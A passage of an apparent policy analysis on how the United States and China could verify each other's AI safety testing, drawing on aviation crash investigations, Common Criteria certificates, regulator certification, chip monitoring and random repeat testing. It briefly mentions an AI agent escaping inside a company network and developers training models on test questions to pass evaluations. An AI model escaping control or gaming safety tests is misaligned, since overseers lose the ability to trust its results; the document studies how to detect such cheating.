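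The investigators therefore exchanged evidence successfully. American experts saw enough to judge whether thousands of other 737s might have the same fault, and they issued no urgent warning. But the investigation failed to give airlines elsewhere an official account of what had happened in the cockpit, although such an account might have helped them prevent a similar crash. Two AI laboratories that investigated an incident together could face the same problem unless they agreed beforehand on what to publish.

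The United States and China still share aviation safety information even though they certify aircraft separately. But aircraft investigators can rely on a 1944 treaty and decades of routine contact, and crashes are much harder to hide than an AI agent's escape inside a company's own network.

### How allies recognise IT security certificates

Governments have been less willing to rely on one another's security certificates for IT products. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what its product protects against, a licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national body issues the certificate. In 1998 the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to accept one another's certificates, and about 30 countries now take part. Experts from other members periodically inspect each national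 body to check that it still follows the rules.

Certificates traditionally carried a level from EAL1 to EAL7, which showed how thoroughly the laboratory had examined the product. A product with a high level can still have flaws. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, and Microsoft kept fixing security holes in it for years.

Members originally accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to EAL2 unless the laboratory had used a jointly written set of requirements for that type of product. The more thorough evaluations were slow and expensive, and their results depended heavily on the laboratory's judgement. The joint requirements reduce this dependence by specifying what to test. Some European countries still accept certificates at higher levels from one another, and any member can refuse a certificate to protect its own national security.

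If close allies had trouble accepting one another's judgement about firewalls, the United States and China are unlikely to accept a general statement that a frontier model is safe. They might accept a much narrower claim, such as a model's score on a test whose questions, settings and scoring rules both sides had written down.

China adopted the Common Criteria in 2001 as national standard GB/T 18336, but never joined the arrangement for recognising certificates. Its laboratories can therefore use the method without China having to accept foreign certificates. China has not explained this choice in much detail, but there are several likely reasons. Joining requires the consent of every existing member, and a country that wants to issue recognised certificates has to let the others inspect its certification body. China's main evaluation centre has links to the Ministry of State Security, so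 neither side would have been comfortable with those inspections. As a member, China would also have had to accept foreign certificates for products it preferred to examine itself.

That preference led to a dispute after China notified the World Trade Organization in August 2007 of a plan to require its own security certificate for 13 types of product, including firewalls, secure routers and database systems. Chinese laboratories would test the products against Chinese standards, and foreign companies feared they would have to hand over their source code. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected. In April 2009 China postponed the requirement by a year and limited it to products the government bought. The reduced scheme took effect in May 2010.

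Companies were already showing source code to evaluators, since an EAL4 evaluation required access to at least part of it. They objected mostly to who would see it. As one compromise, Microsoft had agreed in 2003 to let Chinese government specialists inspect Windows source code under controlled conditions.

For AI, the sensitive material would be a model's weights, or a version of the model with its safeguards off. An American developer could let Chinese testers question such a model in a secure room without giving them a copy. The testers would still see its dangerous answers, and after the Fable 5 order a careful company would ask the Commerce Department first.

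### Certifying a country's regulator

*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes recognising whole countries instead of their companies or models. A new International AI Organization would certify a country after checking that its regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips.

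In aviation, the FAA already assesses foreign regulators in a similar way, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails cannot add new flights to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023.

Under such a scheme, countries would mainly exchange information about their laws, staff and inspections. A foreign inspector could examine how the CAC handled a chatbot filing without seeing the model's weights or learning a working jailbreak. This makes the scheme easier to accept, but also means it would not by itself warn anybody about a dangerous model.

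Inspectors could catch a lax regulator by checking randomly chosen old cases to see whether its staff had followed the rules. They would find it much harder to detect a model that a government had hidden from its own regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines a similar certification of national rules with audits of data centres. Auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be in use for a secret training run.

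In Belfield's plan, only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. That is a strong incentive, but the United States already restricts those sales to China for other reasons and would have to relax its controls before it could offer the chips as a reward. The United States might also fail the inspection, because Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing under its testing scheme. Inspectors would find little federal regulation to certify unless Congress passed a law like the American AI Security Act. China has a compulsory system to inspect, but its secrecy laws could prevent foreign inspectors from seeing the files.

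*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more intrusive way to catch cheating. The draft agreement between the United States and China would ban large training runs. Governments would track chips from the factory and keep any group of more than 16 top chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in monitored facilities. They would look for hidden chips through inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. Their methods might also miss a falsified safety test, even if they revealed a secret data centre.

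### A few common tests for severe risks

MacCarthy's plan to certify models against a few common standards would begin with an exchange of information about AI risks and how to assess and reduce them. Governments could go further and exchange test data on the three risks he names: hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. They would then learn which models were dangerous without accepting each other's certificates.

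How easily the two countries can recognise each other's findings depends partly on what they test for. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest starting point, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons. Hacking is more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. It has also worked with the company on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and the method is being shared with other developers. Chinese developers might be able to use a similar filter even if they could never see the tests behind it.

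Repeating some of the tests would expose many false results. Suppose a laboratory had falsified one in ten of a large set of results. If the other country repeated 20 of the tests, chosen at random, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of them had a falsified result (1 − 0.9²⁰). A different score would not prove fraud, since honest laboratories often disagree, but it would give the testers a reason to compare transcripts. The second laboratory could repeat tests of open-weight models on its own, but it would need the developer to grant it access to closed models.

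A developer could also cheat by training its model on the test questions. Using new questions in each round would make that harder, but secrecy laws in both countries could prevent governments from sharing the most useful ones. Governments could begin with public tests under current law, but those are the easiest to train on.

### Testing in parallel

Under Sheehan's plan, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", neither country would have to recognise the other's certificates or even its test data. Each would test its own models for its own reasons, and officials would warn each other about new dangers and share ways of detecting them. Researchers outside government could discuss the less sensitive subjects. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

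There would be no treaty to violate, but either government could exaggerate how carefully it tested. Sheehan thinks experts can often tell during a discussion whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That seems right, because it is hard to bluff through an hour of questions about how an evaluation handles refusals or failed tool calls. He admits that understanding a danger does not guarantee action against it. A government could send excellent scientists to the discussions and still ignore their results.

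Current law leaves the most room for this approach, at least for published research. Unpublished details would be harder to exchange. Sheehan also wants to keep safety talks separate from bargaining over chips, which is difficult because the trade negotiators lead the current dialogue. He accepts that parallel testing may not be enough as AI advances.

### Building the agencies first

The Asia Society analysis argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but cannot stop a release, while more powerful security agencies have less testing experience. China has a similar gap between the testers in the CnAISDA network and the ministries with authority over companies. According to the analysis, the 2024 Geneva talks did not survive a change of American president because of the same gap, as diplomats and White House staff ran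 them without support from a technical institution.

Stronger agencies would give each country people who could understand a foreign test report, notice suspicious results and get a decision from someone with authority, although the agencies would not automatically exchange anything. No American or Chinese law prevents either government from building such an agency, but CAISI's $10 million budget is small for the work. Choosing partners would be harder. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the CnAISDA members that the Asia Society analysis considers capable of evaluating models, is on the US Entity List.

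The two agencies could learn a good deal by working together before both are ready, so waiting would be a mistake. The FAA began watching the CAAC certify the ARJ21 before it trusted the Chinese regulator. CAISI staff could watch a Chinese laboratory run a public test on an open-weight model, then invite the laboratory's staff to watch them repeat it. Lawyers would have to approve what the two teams could discuss, but neither government would have to accept the other's result.
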